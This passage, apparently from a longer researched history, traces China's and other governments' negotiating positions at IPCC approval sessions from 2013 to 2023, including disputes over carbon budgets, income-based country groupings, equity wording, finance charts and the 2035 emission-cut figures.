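| More than 50% | up to about 1,210 GtC | 1.7°C |
| More than 66% | up to about 1,000 GtC | 2.0°C |

These budgets allow only for the warming that carbon dioxide causes. Methane and other gases add to it, so the actual limit on carbon dioxide emissions is lower. By 2013 humanity had used more than half of the smallest budget and would use up the rest in about 30 years at the emission rate of the time, according to Yeo's *Chinese government objected to scientists including carbon budget in IPCC Summary*, a news report on governments' written comments.

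Lahn (2020) argues in *Changing climate change* that the carbon budget changed climate change as a public issue by replacing the question of what rate of emissions would be best with a fixed limit. Under that limit, every tonne one country emits leaves less for the others. This was awkward for China, which had been the largest emitter since 2007 and whose emissions were still growing.

However, a budget also draws attention to who has used it so far. Yeo cites an estimate that China was responsible for about 8 percent of historical emissions and the United States for 20 percent. If half of the 1,000 GtC had been used, China had emitted roughly 40 GtC and the United States 100. If governments had divided the whole budget by population, China, with almost a fifth of the world's people, would have been entitled to about 190 GtC and would have had most of it left. The United States, with less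 than a twentieth, would already have used about twice its share. The budget therefore threatened China only if governments ignored past emissions when dividing it, and nobody had agreed on how to divide it. Christiana Figueres, who led the UN's climate work, said that the budget could not be the basis of the treaty talks because "politically it would be very difficult".

### China's questions in Stockholm

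Qin Dahe was again a co-chair of Working Group I, this time with the Swiss climate scientist Thomas Stocker. The draft summary stated that human influence was "extremely likely" (at least 95 percent) to have been the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. In Paris, China had tried to weaken a less certain version of this finding. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records no such attempt by China in Stockholm, where Saudi Arabia alone opposed a sentence about the growing evidence for human influence.

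China's main concern was now the carbon budget. Before the session, the government had asked the authors in writing to remove it from the summary, calling it an "argument with much uncertainty" that did not belong among the key conclusions. It also wanted the budget removed from the longer Technical Summary, which governments do not edit line by line. The authors refused, replying that the concept was "well established in the peer-reviewed scientific literature" and an integral part of the report.

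The range of k in the table shows that the finding was uncertain. But the authors had estimated the uncertainty, and a finding with a known margin of error can still be a key finding. Mat Collins, one of the lead authors, told Yeo that they had assessed the uncertainties and included the caveats.

In the plenary, China, Saudi Arabia and India said that they had difficulty understanding why the relationship between emissions and warming was linear. China, supported by Saudi Arabia, suggested replacing "approximately linear" with "positively correlated". This would have removed the basis of the carbon budget without mentioning it, because knowing only that more carbon goes with more warming is not enough to calculate how much carbon is compatible with 2°C. The authors could hardly have called the new phrase false, because a rising straight line is also a positive correlation. The UK and Ireland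 supported the original text, and the approved summary still describes the relationship as approximately linear.

Other governments were also uneasy about the draft's single budget of 1,000 GtC for a "likely" chance of staying below 2°C. Japan questioned "likely", and the United States warned against language that could seem to prescribe policy. An informal group then worked out the three budgets, which several delegates considered more neutral. They were right, because choosing among the three means deciding how much risk to accept, which is a decision for governments. But a government that favoured a larger budget could now also cite 1,560 GtC without mentioning that it gave a lower chance of staying below 2°C.

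China, Kenya and Venezuela complained that a related passage on emissions between 2012 and 2100 was confusing because it gave both averages and ranges. Germany wanted to keep it. The adopted text gives ranges, and a new table lists the emissions for each scenario.

Piers Forster, another author, told Yeo that the Chinese had "played with a straight bat", meaning that they only asked for clarification of the science and did not challenge it. This is hard to reconcile with the written request, which challenged whether the finding was solid enough for the summary. But Forster was talking about the negotiations, and by then China had apparently given up on removing the budget. His account is compatible with that of Collins, who said that the Chinese led a long debate about how the relationship could be so simple. That is a sensible question about a system as complicated as the climate, and the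 authors had an answer. It is also how a well-prepared delegation would object under rules that bar political objections, so Forster could not tell from the scientific questions why China asked them.

Some of China's other requests made the text more precise. The draft used "pre-industrial" for the years 1850 to 1900, although the report's glossary dated the pre-industrial period to before 1750. China proposed writing "1850–1900" instead. The EU and Belgium objected that policymakers use "pre-industrial", the baseline for governments' 2°C limit, but a contact group removed the term. China and Japan also opposed linking the high sea levels of the last warm period, more than 116,000 years ago, to a particular temperature, because other mechanisms had contributed. The final text gives the temperature but mentions that the Earth's orbit was different then.

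### China's comments on the Berlin draft

In its written comments on the Working Group III draft, China objected to the choice of emissions measures. In the main comment, which Hughes reprints, China wrote that the draft highlighted the flow of emissions in recent years "in a selective manner" and neglected stocks, the amounts that had accumulated over time. China added that the draft concentrated on 2000 to 2010, that the results depended heavily on the choice of those years, and that the draft gave cumulative carbon dioxide emissions without considering population. China wanted the summary to cover stocks and flows, total and per capita emissions, and absolute and relative growth. It asked in particular for historical emissions per person in each of five world regions.

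The request suited China, whose emissions had grown fastest in the decade that the draft emphasized. It was also scientifically reasonable, because Working Group I had just established that cumulative emissions largely determine warming, and a summary limited to recent emissions would have left out the quantity that matters most. Recent growth is still relevant, though, because it helps governments see where future emissions will come from.

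The same disagreement continued sentence by sentence in Berlin, where 107 governments met from 7 to 12 April 2014. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of the IPCC Working Group III* (2014), China and Canada questioned an opening statement that emissions had risen faster from 2000 to 2010 than in each of the previous three decades. The revised statement is that emissions continued to increase from 1970 to 2010, with larger absolute increases towards the end. The revision removed little information, because the next sentence still gives average growth of 2.2 percent a year for 2000 to 2010 and 1.3 percent for 1970 to 2000.

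Another sentence stated with high confidence that more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 gigatonnes, had occurred in the last 40 years. A reader could infer that the early emissions of Europe and North America mattered less than people thought. China asked how the authors could have high confidence when the forestry figures were so uncertain. An author explained that the confidence applied to the general statement, which would hold even if the exact numbers were off. After consultations with China, the authors removed the numbers and changed "more than half" to "about half". The draft's figures give 55 percent, so both versions were defensible.

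China also tried to restore a sentence from an earlier draft, which stated that emissions embodied in infrastructure were more than five times higher per person in industrialized countries than in developing ones. Saudi Arabia supported this, but the United States, the UK and the Netherlands opposed it. The sentence stayed out, which shows that developed countries could also keep an unwelcome comparison out of the summary.

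### Two ways of sorting countries

The draft sorted countries by income, using the World Bank's four categories: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. The UNFCCC has only two groups. Annex I lists the developed countries, and all the others are non-Annex I, or developing, countries.

Both methods show that most of the recent growth in emissions took place outside the rich countries. The treaty's division hides China's growth by placing China in a group with India, Bangladesh and most of Africa, where average emissions per person are low. In a comment that Hughes reprints, a government pointed out that several members of this group, including China, South Africa and Saudi Arabia, already emitted as much per person as some Annex I countries. The income categories, based on 2010 classifications, place China in the upper-middle group. The poorest countries are in a separate group with low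 emissions, and the growth is concentrated in a smaller group that China dominates.

The authors had good reasons for grouping countries by income. Income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and the literature used it widely. Having four groups made the countries within each group as similar as possible and the groups as different as possible. The authors said that using only two groups would make the low-income countries invisible. Supporters of the draft added that the terms "developed" and "developing" had no robust definition.

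The objectors' best argument was that the IPCC authors had kept each country in one income group for the whole period from 1970 to 2010, even if it had become much richer in the meantime. Malaysia and the Philippines took the lead in making this argument, according to Raman's *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting*, which gives the fullest account of the objectors' case. Raman works for the Third World Network, which generally sides with developing countries.

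Suppose four equally poor countries each emit 10 units in 1970. By 2010, two have industrialized and emit 30 units each, while the other two are still poor and emit 12 each. If we sort the countries by their 1970 income, they form a single group whose emissions rose from 40 to 84. If we sort them by their 2010 income, the emissions of a middle-income group tripled from 20 to 60, while those of a low-income group rose only from 20 to 24. All of these numbers are correct, but the middle-income group was bound to show fast growth because countries entered it by industrializing.

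Marc Fleurbaey, a Princeton economist and one of the report's authors, found something similar in the real data when he compared two base years. China joined the upper-middle-income group only in 2010. Sorting countries by 2005 income therefore puts three quarters of the rise in emissions in the lower-middle-income group, and readers might conclude that those countries need money and technology. Sorting by 2010 income moves China's emissions growth to the upper-middle-income group, and readers might conclude that its members should cut their emissions. Fleurbaey told Energy Daily that the two versions were "equally faithful to the underlying data" but differed markedly in their political implications.

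The objection was therefore sound, but it was not a reason to use the treaty's division, which has the same flaw. Governments drew up the Annex I list in 1992, and Singapore and Qatar have counted as developing countries ever since, although they have become very rich. Showing the results for more than one base year would have been a better remedy.

Saudi Arabia made a broader argument, which *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014) gives in full. Saudi Arabia argued that one cannot group countries by income and then compare the groups' emissions, because income and emissions are correlated. This is wrong. Researchers often group people or countries by one variable to see how another varies with it, for example by age to compare rates of illness. Grouping by income causes a problem only when countries move between groups over the period.

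Several countries, including China, also objected that the categories departed from the IPCC's usual practice of using regions or the treaty's groups. Developing countries had already opposed similar income categories in March 2014, at the Working Group II session in Yokohama, and that summary used "developed" and "developing" instead.

Few people in Berlin thought the dispute was only about method. The countries opposed to the income categories said openly that negotiators would use the summary in the treaty talks. They suspected that developed countries wanted to split the developing countries and give the richer ones new obligations. Supporters of the draft replied that the categories were only a way of presenting the data and had no meaning outside the IPCC. But Raman reports that some developed countries called the information the "weapon" they needed for the negotiations.

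### Three days in the contact group

The contact group on the income categories met for three days. Because the Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name countries in contact groups, the list of objectors comes mainly from Raman. It includes China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Bolivia, Venezuela, Egypt, the Bahamas, the Maldives, Botswana, Qatar, Jordan and Syria. The EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Norway, New Zealand and several European governments defended the draft. The objectors were not all large or fast-growing emitters, since the Bahamas and the Maldives emit very little and are threatened by rising seas. Not all developing countries agreed with the objectors, and Mexico, Madagascar and Saint Lucia were among those that later expressed concern about the deletions.

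It is hard to say how prominent China was among the objectors. David Victor, a lead author, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. People close to the session told the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, that Saudi Arabia had objected with the backing of other countries. The think tank listed eight of these countries, and China was not among them, but the list was not meant to be complete. China's position is not in doubt, but it probably did not have to lead, because so many others were making the same case.

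The group considered three compromises. Sweden suggested a footnote to allay the concerns of developing countries, but they replied that it did not address the flaws in the method. The Netherlands proposed new wording that kept the income categories, and the objectors rejected that too. On the last day, the authors offered to remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on methods, but keep four largely unchanged groups. This also failed, unsurprisingly, since it renamed the groups without changing the method or the political consequences.

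On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, the German economist who co-chaired Working Group III, told the plenary there was no consensus and proposed deleting the figures. The delegates agreed. The footnote rule was little help here because a footnote would have had to name some fifteen dissenting countries, including China, India and Brazil.

Four figures were removed. Three used the income groups to show emissions, trends in emissions, and the difference between counting emissions where goods are produced and where they are consumed. The fourth showed carbon dioxide emissions by region. The contact group then met again to find wording for the accompanying text. Many participants opposed the terms "developed countries" and "developing countries", and the authors thought that phrases like "some other countries" added nothing. At the authors' suggestion, the group deleted the text too, including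 two paragraphs on how emissions growth and emissions per person differed between regions and income groups. According to Ritter, the final round of talks lasted 20 hours.

One country asked that the summary at least mention the chapters containing the missing material. In the plenary, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt insisted that no such references remain. The United States, Slovenia, Norway, France and Canada wanted to keep two that were already in the draft. After more consultations, the delegates deleted them, which made the analysis harder to find. Removing the references is harder to defend than the objection to the figures, because governments had no power to edit the chapters and a reference would not have endorsed the method. According to Raman, the developing countries objected because they believed it would.

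Germany also proposed a sentence from an earlier draft stating that ten countries had produced about 70 percent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2010. The sentence did not use income or the treaty's groups, so none of the objections to the method applied, but the delegates could not agree on it.

At the closing session, twelve developing countries attached reservations or conditions to their acceptance of the underlying report, most of them because the chapters still used the income categories. The twelve included Bolivia, India and Saudi Arabia, whose reservation the IPCC noted in its report of the session. China was not among them. It had already got the categories removed from the summary, and it could not have changed the chapters by opposing them.

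### What China lost

The deletions also removed material that China had reason to want. China had asked for data by region, and the regional figure was deleted with the others. The comparison of emissions by production and by consumption would also have helped China, which made many goods for export. Counting emissions where people consume the goods moves part of China's total to Europe and North America. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many delegates regretted losing this comparison.

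China's request for historical emissions per person also failed. The closest statement in the summary, which came from another contact group, is that countries' "past and future contributions" to the accumulation of greenhouse gases are different. Some developing countries had wanted a clear reference to historical contributions, while developed countries preferred to stress future ones. The sentence mentions both and gives no numbers, much like the Bangkok footnote.

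China seems to have considered the trade worthwhile. A chart that separated its growth from that of poorer countries could have hurt it in the treaty talks, where China could argue from history and population without the IPCC's help. Chris Field, who had co-chaired the Yokohama session, told Ritter that governments have a "one-way valve" and can only remove findings from a summary. This describes the dispute over country groups well, because each side could block the other's preferred comparison but could not get its own approved. It is too strong as a general rule, since the authors accepted many additions in Berlin.

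### The section on international cooperation

The summary's last section, on agreements between countries, called the UNFCCC the "central" forum for addressing climate change. The Maldives, China, Brazil, Venezuela and others wanted "primary", while the United States argued that other bodies also played a part. A contact group took over the whole section and settled on "the main multilateral forum". According to Raman, the group cut the section from eight long paragraphs covering two pages to six short ones on half a page.

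Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped write the section, protested in an open letter to the IPCC's leaders on 25 April 2014. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard 2014) quotes Stavins as writing that the group had spent two hours removing any text that was "uncomfortable for any one individual government". Almost 75 percent of the section's text was gone by the end. Stavins called the result a summary by policymakers, not for them.

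Raman's paragraph count supports the claim about the size of the cuts. Stavins blamed the governments in general, and there is no good reason to blame China in particular. China and its allies opposed the United States in the argument that led to the contact group, and no public record shows who asked for which deletion. The group also met late in the session, when deleting text was the quickest way to finish.

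### The authors publish the figures

In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles by some of the report's authors. One, by Victor and two colleagues, included deleted material. According to Hughes, the authors published all the figures that governments had removed. In a chart that Howard describes, Asia accounts for much of the recent growth in emissions, and Latin America, Africa and the Middle East account for less. People in developed countries still emitted the most on average, but those countries' total emissions were growing much more slowly. Victor concluded that developed countries should do more, but that it was "not mathematically possible" to stabilize the climate without developing countries.

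Victor also said that almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the dispute. He may be right about the proportion, but there were warning signs. Hughes reprints several government comments about country groups, including China's request for regional data, and the Yokohama session had removed similar categories weeks earlier.

In the second article, Fleurbaey, Navroz Dubash and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on the report, disagreed with Victor. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute's summary, they thought it "misleadingly simple" to speak of government overreach. In their view, governments had not suppressed a neutral way of grouping countries, because there wasn't one. The report's authors had chosen one of several possible groupings without fully thinking through its political implications. The three wanted to keep the approval procedure but have scientists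 and governments discuss such choices earlier.

The third article was by Edenhofer and Jan Minx, who had run the Working Group's support staff. Edenhofer denied that the document had become a summary by policymakers. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, quotes the article as calling the approved version "scientifically credible", because its authors had made sure every change was consistent with the underlying report. But Edenhofer was unhappy with the outcome. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), he said that the authors had tried to be open about their assumptions and to debate facts and values rationally, and that this approach "came under attack in Berlin".

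Fleurbaey and the other two authors had the better argument about the charts. The choice of base year decided which group appeared to cause the growth, so the summary should not have presented only one version. This justified correcting the charts, for instance by adding a second base year, but it did not justify removing them along with the regional data and the references to the chapters. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that China or its allies asked for such a correction. A second base year would still have shown China's emissions growing quickly, but in a different group.

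## 2018–2023: Equity, finance and technology in the 1.5°C report and the Sixth Assessment

In December 2015, twenty months after the Berlin session, governments adopted the Paris Agreement. It aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Every country, including China, now submits its own plan for cutting emissions, called a nationally determined contribution. The agreement did not settle how much money developed countries should provide, on what terms they should share technology, or how much past emissions should count.

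China's requests at IPCC sessions changed as well. In 2007 it had asked authors to lower their confidence in some of their main findings. From 2018 it argued mostly about what the findings implied for developing countries, and in 2022 it even got the authors to raise a confidence level. This is partly because the 1.5°C report and Working Group III's 2022 summary deal more with responses to climate change than with its causes.

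### Seven hours on equity in Incheon

The Paris conference had invited the IPCC to write a special report on warming of 1.5°C, and governments met in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018 to approve its summary. The longest dispute involving China concerned two paragraphs on international cooperation. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) describes the dispute in detail. Bose and Raman write for the Third World Network and rely partly on unnamed delegates from developing countries, so their view of who was being unreasonable is one-sided. But they also reproduce the draft and the approved text, so readers can compare the two.

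Paragraph D.6.3 of the draft stated that international cooperation "can support" climate action in developing countries and vulnerable regions by giving them access to finance and technology. Paragraph D.6.4 stated that collective efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C can strengthen the global response, advance sustainable development and help end poverty. Neither paragraph mentioned equity.

Developing countries, led by China, wanted both paragraphs to start from equity and to make clear how much developing countries depend on international support. The Maldives, Egypt and Pakistan also argued for this in the huddle. The United States replied that nothing in the underlying report suggested that finance and technology were required to reach 1.5°C. Egypt and others then pointed to passages in the chapters and the Technical Summary, including the words "principle of equity and fairness". The US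 delegation proposed "equity and effectiveness" instead, on the grounds that equity and fairness meant the same thing. It also said countries might misuse the phrase in the UNFCCC by presenting equity as endorsed by science.

The huddle took more than seven hours. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Draft | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| International cooperation | "can support" climate action | "is a critical enabler" |
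| Equity | Not mentioned | "taking into account equity as well as effectiveness" |
| Differences between countries | Not mentioned | "in ways that reflect different circumstances and capabilities" |
| Confidence level | High | High |

China gained more on finance and technology than on equity. A "critical enabler" of climate action is hard to do without, whereas something that "can support" it may be useful but dispensable. On equity, the United States kept out the word "principle", which would have suggested a rule that governments ought to follow. The approved phrase about circumstances and capabilities resembles the UNFCCC's "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", but it does not mention responsibilities.

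The American worry about misuse was reasonable, since evidence cannot show which principle of fairness governments should adopt. But the summary could have reported that the literature discusses such a principle, and not endorsed it. The phrase was also in the underlying report, which should have counted in its favour under the IPCC's own rules.

### Other disputes in Incheon

India took the lead on historical emissions. The draft gave only the remaining carbon budget (what humanity can still emit). India also wanted the total budget for 1.5°C and the share already used. The authors first told the contact group that this was impossible. They later conceded that it was possible but said their chapters did not contain the numbers. The approved summary states that past emissions had used up about 2,200 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide by the end of 2017, and that 580 gigatonnes remained for a 50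 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C. It adds that the report did not assess the total.

Adding the 2,200 gigatonnes already emitted to the remaining 580 gives 2,780 gigatonnes, of which humanity had used 79 percent. At the emission rate of the time, 42 gigatonnes a year, the rest would last about 14 years. France and Germany wanted the summary to give the number of years, and the authors were reluctant to do that too. They therefore resisted simple arithmetic that would have helped both India's case about past emissions and the European case for urgency.

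Saudi Arabia wanted to delete every reference to countries' own climate plans, arguing that governments had excluded these plans when they agreed the report's outline. The draft said that the current plans would not limit warming to 1.5°C, even with very challenging cuts after 2030. This finding stayed in, but the final text called the plans "nationally stated mitigation ambitions". Saudi Arabia still expressed substantial disagreement.

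Some developing countries also objected to "medium confidence" for findings that came from a single study, though Bose and Raman do not name China among them. One such finding was that 13 percent of the world's land would change from one type of ecosystem to another at 2°C of warming, and about half as much at 1.5°C. The study had compared 1°C with 2°C, and the authors had interpolated the figure for 1.5°C. After the objections, the summary kept the same confidence level but added the figure for 1°C, 4 percent, which made the estimate easier to check. A straight line between 4 and 13 percent gives 8.5 percent at 1.5°C, about a third less than at 2°C. The summary still puts the reduction at about 50 percent, so the authors must have used some other method.

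### An investment chart and four words

Because of the pandemic, governments approved the three Working Group summaries of the Sixth Assessment online, between August 2021 and April 2022. Finance and technology mattered most in Working Group III, which met from 21 March to 4 April 2022. *Summary of the 56th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Davenport et al., 2022) reports that the group had approved only 3 percent of its text halfway through the session, compared with 22 percent for Working Group I and 10 percent for Working Group II at the same point. India, supported by China, complained that equity was getting less attention because the draft relied heavily on climate models. India also complained of constant pressure not to distinguish between developed and developing countries.

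That distinction led to a chart being dropped from the summary. The draft chart compared existing investment in cutting emissions with the investment needed, grouping countries as "developed" and "developing". Germany asked for a clear definition of the two categories. The United States objected to the classification and said that the underlying datasets were incompatible. India objected that the chart ignored developed countries' obligation to help close the gap.

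The authors produced a new version that showed the same needs by region. China insisted on the original categories. The United States refused, calling the original chart policy prescriptive and saying that the regional version gave the same information. The authors pointed out that the accompanying text already mentioned the needs of developing countries several times, but this persuaded nobody. The Co-Chair then announced, with deep regret, that the IPCC's Bureau was withdrawing the chart.

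Tanzania asked for one more attempt, and thirteen countries, including Mexico and Chile, spoke in favour of the regional version. China, supported by Bolivia and Ecuador, replied that the terms "developing" and "developed" did not change the meaning of the chart, and that it could not accept a version without them. Belgium asked whether the summary could at least keep the part that showed investment by sector, but the whole chart was dropped, which a frustrated co-chair said was "due to four words".

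China and the United States each argued that its preferred labels left the information unchanged, but if either had believed this, it could have accepted the other's version. The labels mattered because under the UNFCCC developed countries are supposed to provide finance to developing ones. A chart of what developing countries need therefore also suggests who should pay, while a chart of what Africa or Latin America needs does so much less. Each country blocked a version the other could accept, so both were responsible for the loss. China was more isolated at the end, but it was defending the authors' original categories. In Berlin it had done the opposite, helping to remove the authors' country groups.

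The dispute over terms also affected the text on emissions. A contact group agreed to replace "developed" and "developing" countries with regional groups. Bolivia, which had not been in the contact group, objected in the plenary, and China, India, South Africa, Ecuador and Egypt supported it. The United States answered that even the UN's statisticians had dropped the two categories. They did so shortly after October 2021, the report's cutoff date for literature. The plenary eventually removed the regional details from the paragraph and referred readers to a figure. China accepted this, while India said it was profoundly disappointed.

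### Finance, development and confidence in 2022

China had more success with a sentence on finance. The draft said that tracked financial flows fell short of the levels needed. The authors proposed replacing this with a statement that "mitigation investments need to increase significantly". China and Bolivia objected, and the plenary approved the original sentence. The difference is small, but China's objection fits its argument about the chart. A shortfall in financial flows, unlike a need for more investment, raises the question of who has failed to provide the money.

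The dispute over sustainable development was partly about whether it requires faster mitigation. According to the draft, "Sustainable development cannot be achieved without accelerating climate change mitigation". In the discussion of a similar sentence, China, India, South Africa and Saudi Arabia proposed saying only that climate action "can help" sustainable development. Thirteen countries, mostly European but including Chile and three Caribbean islands, opposed this. The authors offered a compromise in which climate action is "critical" to sustainable development, and India got the word "equitable" added. The approved headline uses the same wording, which is much stronger than "can help" but, unlike the draft, does not rule out sustainable development without faster mitigation.

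China's most striking request was to raise the confidence level of a finding about transport. The draft stated that technology transfer and finance would help developing countries "leapfrog" polluting transport systems and go straight to cleaner ones. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia were uneasy about this because of the high costs and the lack of charging infrastructure. At Canada's suggestion, the authors weakened the claim to say that technology transfer and finance "can" do this. Then, in response to China, they raised the confidence level to "high". The two changes were consistent, because it is easier to be confident in a weaker claim. Unlike in Brussels, China wanted more confidence here, in a finding that supported its case for technology transfer.

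Templeton and colleagues record few attempts by China to weaken the certainty of a finding. The draft described the rise in emissions between 2010 and 2019 as the highest "recorded in human history". China pointed out that the records began only in 1970, and the phrase became "on record", which was a fair correction. China also asked for percentages in place of likelihood terms because they are easier for non-native English speakers, a change that would have made the text more exact. Saudi Arabia was more inclined to dispute confidence levels, and persuaded the authors to lower one from high to medium in a paragraph on the cost of cutting emissions.

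Other countries besides China also slowed the discussions. Templeton and colleagues write that a few countries dominated them by seeking major changes, but that many others insisted on adding details. The summary grew from 43 to 63 pages.

### Attribution in Interlaken

The Synthesis Report combines the findings of the three Working Groups and the special reports. It has a Summary for Policymakers and a longer report that governments adopt page by page. Governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, from 13 to 19 March 2023 to consider both. The main record of the meeting is the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023).

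The summary opens by stating that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records no objection to this headline from China or anyone else. That shows little about China's position, because the authors had taken much of the text word for word from summaries that governments had already approved. To dispute the finding, China would have had to go back on its earlier agreement.

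The closest thing to a dispute over attribution was about a figure showing the chain of causes from emissions to warming. France wanted it in the summary, and fifteen countries supported this, including the United States, Togo and Tunisia. Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it. India suggested adding a figure on historical emissions by region, which it said would give policymakers the full picture. A huddle failed to agree, and the figure stayed out, which disappointed many of the authors. The Bulletin does not give China's reason. India's suggestion implies that India, at least, would have accepted a figure about causes if another one showed which regions the emissions had come from.

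China also supported India's request to divide historical emissions into two periods. The draft had concentrated on 1990 to 2019. The summary now states that 58 percent of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850 came before 1990 and 42 percent after. The draft also stated that average annual emissions were higher in 2010–2019 than in any earlier decade. China then asked for the growth rate, and the authors added that emissions had grown by 1.3 percent a year, compared with 2.1 percent in the decade before. Readers need both facts to see the trend. China had resisted a sentence about accelerating emissions in Berlin, but now that growth had slowed, it wanted the rate included.

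### The cuts needed by 2035

The most publicized change in Interlaken concerned how fast emissions must fall. In modelled pathways that give at least an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, greenhouse gas emissions fall 60 percent from 2019 levels by 2035, and carbon dioxide emissions fall 65 percent. Millan and Roston write in *How China, US, Norway Played Down a Critical UN Climate Document*, a Bloomberg story based on the Bulletin's report, that Chinese negotiators successfully lobbied to delete these figures from the text.

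This is true, but it leaves out how the change came about. Tanzania, supported by China, India and Saudi Arabia, was the first to argue that the sentence had too many numbers, and proposed moving them to a footnote. Belgium, supported by Finland and the United States, suggested a table. China later tried to delete a reference to 2035 from a footnote, against opposition from Norway, the United States, the United Kingdom and France. After another huddle, China proposed putting all the numbers and dates in a table directly below the paragraph, and the authors agreed.

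China had an obvious reason to dislike the figures. It planned for its emissions to peak shortly before 2030, which made a 65 percent cut five years later very unlikely. The figures are global averages and do not bind any one country, but other governments could still use them to criticize China's plan. Moving them to a table probably did China little good, because they are at least as easy to find there as in a long sentence, and Millan and Roston quoted from the table.

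### Who should share technology

China did worse on technology transfer. One paragraph covered how efforts to cut emissions can go faster and further when they are part of wider development. India, Bolivia and China wanted to add that the pace and depth of cuts depend on technology transfer, other support, and fair access to the remaining carbon budget. The United States opposed the addition. Millan and Roston attribute its opposition to developed countries' sensitivity about intellectual property. The IPCC authors also declined the addition because other paragraphs covered the subject.

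The paragraph listed conditions that differ between countries, including "history". When it came back, China and Bolivia said that "history" was too vague and asked for "historical responsibilities" instead. The authors answered that governments had approved "history" in 2022. Reusing approved wording saved time, but it also meant that a country that had lost an argument in an earlier session was likely to lose it again.

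China then proposed its own sentence in the section on international cooperation, stating that cooperation on technology transfer to developing countries "is insufficient due to political and legal barriers". The authors thought that an earlier paragraph already made the point. China tried again on Sunday morning, and the United States objected that the sentence lacked "line of sight", meaning a clear basis in the underlying report. The Bulletin does not record that the plenary accepted the sentence. The American objection was strong, because the sentence gave a cause for the failure of cooperation and the Bulletin does not mention China citing a chapter in support.

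Some of China's smaller requests on finance succeeded. The plenary added "developing countries" to a list of those who need better access to finance. China also asked why "developing countries" had become "developing regions" in another paragraph. An author replied that they were "as depleted as delegates" and could not remember, and they restored "developing countries".

### What other countries changed

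China was one of many countries that changed the text in Interlaken. The Bulletin says that no single delegation dominated the discussions. The table lists some of the other successful requests.

| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Qualify the finding that existing fossil fuel infrastructure will use up more than the 1.5°C budget | The authors added "without additional abatement"; Germany thought this seemed policy prescriptive |
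| India | Give more prominence to a footnote that most modelled pathways make no explicit assumptions about global equity | The authors moved the point into the main text |
| Germany and Denmark | Emphasize wind and solar power | The authors added their large contribution to cutting emissions |
| Brazil | Balance a passage on electric vehicles | The authors added a sentence on biofuels |
| Switzerland | Replace "strong" emissions cuts in the headline on future warming | The cuts became "deep, rapid, and sustained" |

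The United States was more successful at keeping text out. The draft stated that the tenth of households with the highest emissions per person produce 34 to 45 percent of household emissions. India wanted to add that about two thirds of these households live in developed countries (Bose and Bomzan, 2023, *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval*). Kenya, Mexico, Niger and others supported India, but the sentence stayed as it was because the United States objected. China and its allies had kept the charts out in much the same way in Berlin.

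Bose and Bomzan, who also write for the Third World Network, accuse developed countries of hypocrisy for complaining about delays while causing some themselves. The record partly supports them. For example, the United States led long resistance to a statement that past emissions had limited countries' options for development, although governments had approved similar language in 2022. The statement went in anyway. But developing countries also reopened approved text, as China did with "history".

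Saudi Arabia opposed Denmark's proposed sentence that electricity from solar panels and wind was now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions. The authors replaced it with a more cautious statement that, in some regions and sectors, keeping high-emission systems may cost more than replacing them. Millan and Roston report instead that Saudi Arabia opposed a sentence calling fossil fuels the "root cause" of climate change. They seem to have misread the Bulletin, which attributes that phrase to Finland, speaking in the same discussion.

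Their account of Norway is also doubtful. They write that Norway forced a change from "deep, rapid, and sustained" cuts to "strong" ones in one paragraph. The Bulletin reports the change but does not name a country. A Norwegian official told them that Norway supported stressing the urgency of cuts but agreed that other parts of the summary already did so. This is at least plausible, since the stronger phrase appears elsewhere, including in the headline that Switzerland changed.

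### An emptying room

The session was due to end on Friday, 17 March, but ran 49 hours over, until Sunday evening. By Saturday night many delegates had left because they could not change their travel plans. The IPCC's secretariat had offered to rebook flights for those from developing countries, but almost none of them could stay. When Brazil's delegate left on Sunday, no country from South America remained, and the African delegates had already gone. Bose and Bomzan list only China, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Cuba as the developing countries present for the formal adoption. Their list is incomplete, since the Bulletin records Mexico speaking in that part of the meeting, but there were certainly far fewer delegates in the room by then.

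India called the process "compromised". China asked how the IPCC could adopt the report on behalf of all its members when some had been unable to stay until the end. The remaining delegates informally agreed to change the text only if they absolutely had to, because adding or removing important information would be unfair while so many others were absent.

This made the authors' latest version hard to change. On Sunday, Denmark asked to add the years in which emissions must peak to a headline. The United States and Saudi Arabia, which rarely agreed that week, both wanted to keep the authors' text because so few delegates were left, and the authors did not add the years. By then, too few countries remained to form contact groups.

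The absent countries still had some protection. In a sentence about who would suffer most from delayed action, the authors proposed replacing a list that included small island states with a general reference to developing countries. Norway, Egypt and others refused to remove the islands while most of the islands' delegates were away. But others had to argue for the islands, and nobody could ask them what they would have accepted in exchange. China, by contrast, could defend its own wording until the end.

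It did so again on Sunday afternoon, when the plenary turned to the longer report. This included an investment chart from Working Group III that governments had not approved in 2022, and the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada and the United States asked for its removal for that reason. China and Mexico said that many developing countries wanted to keep it. The IPCC's chair, Hoesung Lee, asked delegates not to spend any more time on its merits, and they adopted the page with the chart. The United States recorded its opposition.

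## 2024–2026: Disputes over outlines and deadlines before any text exists

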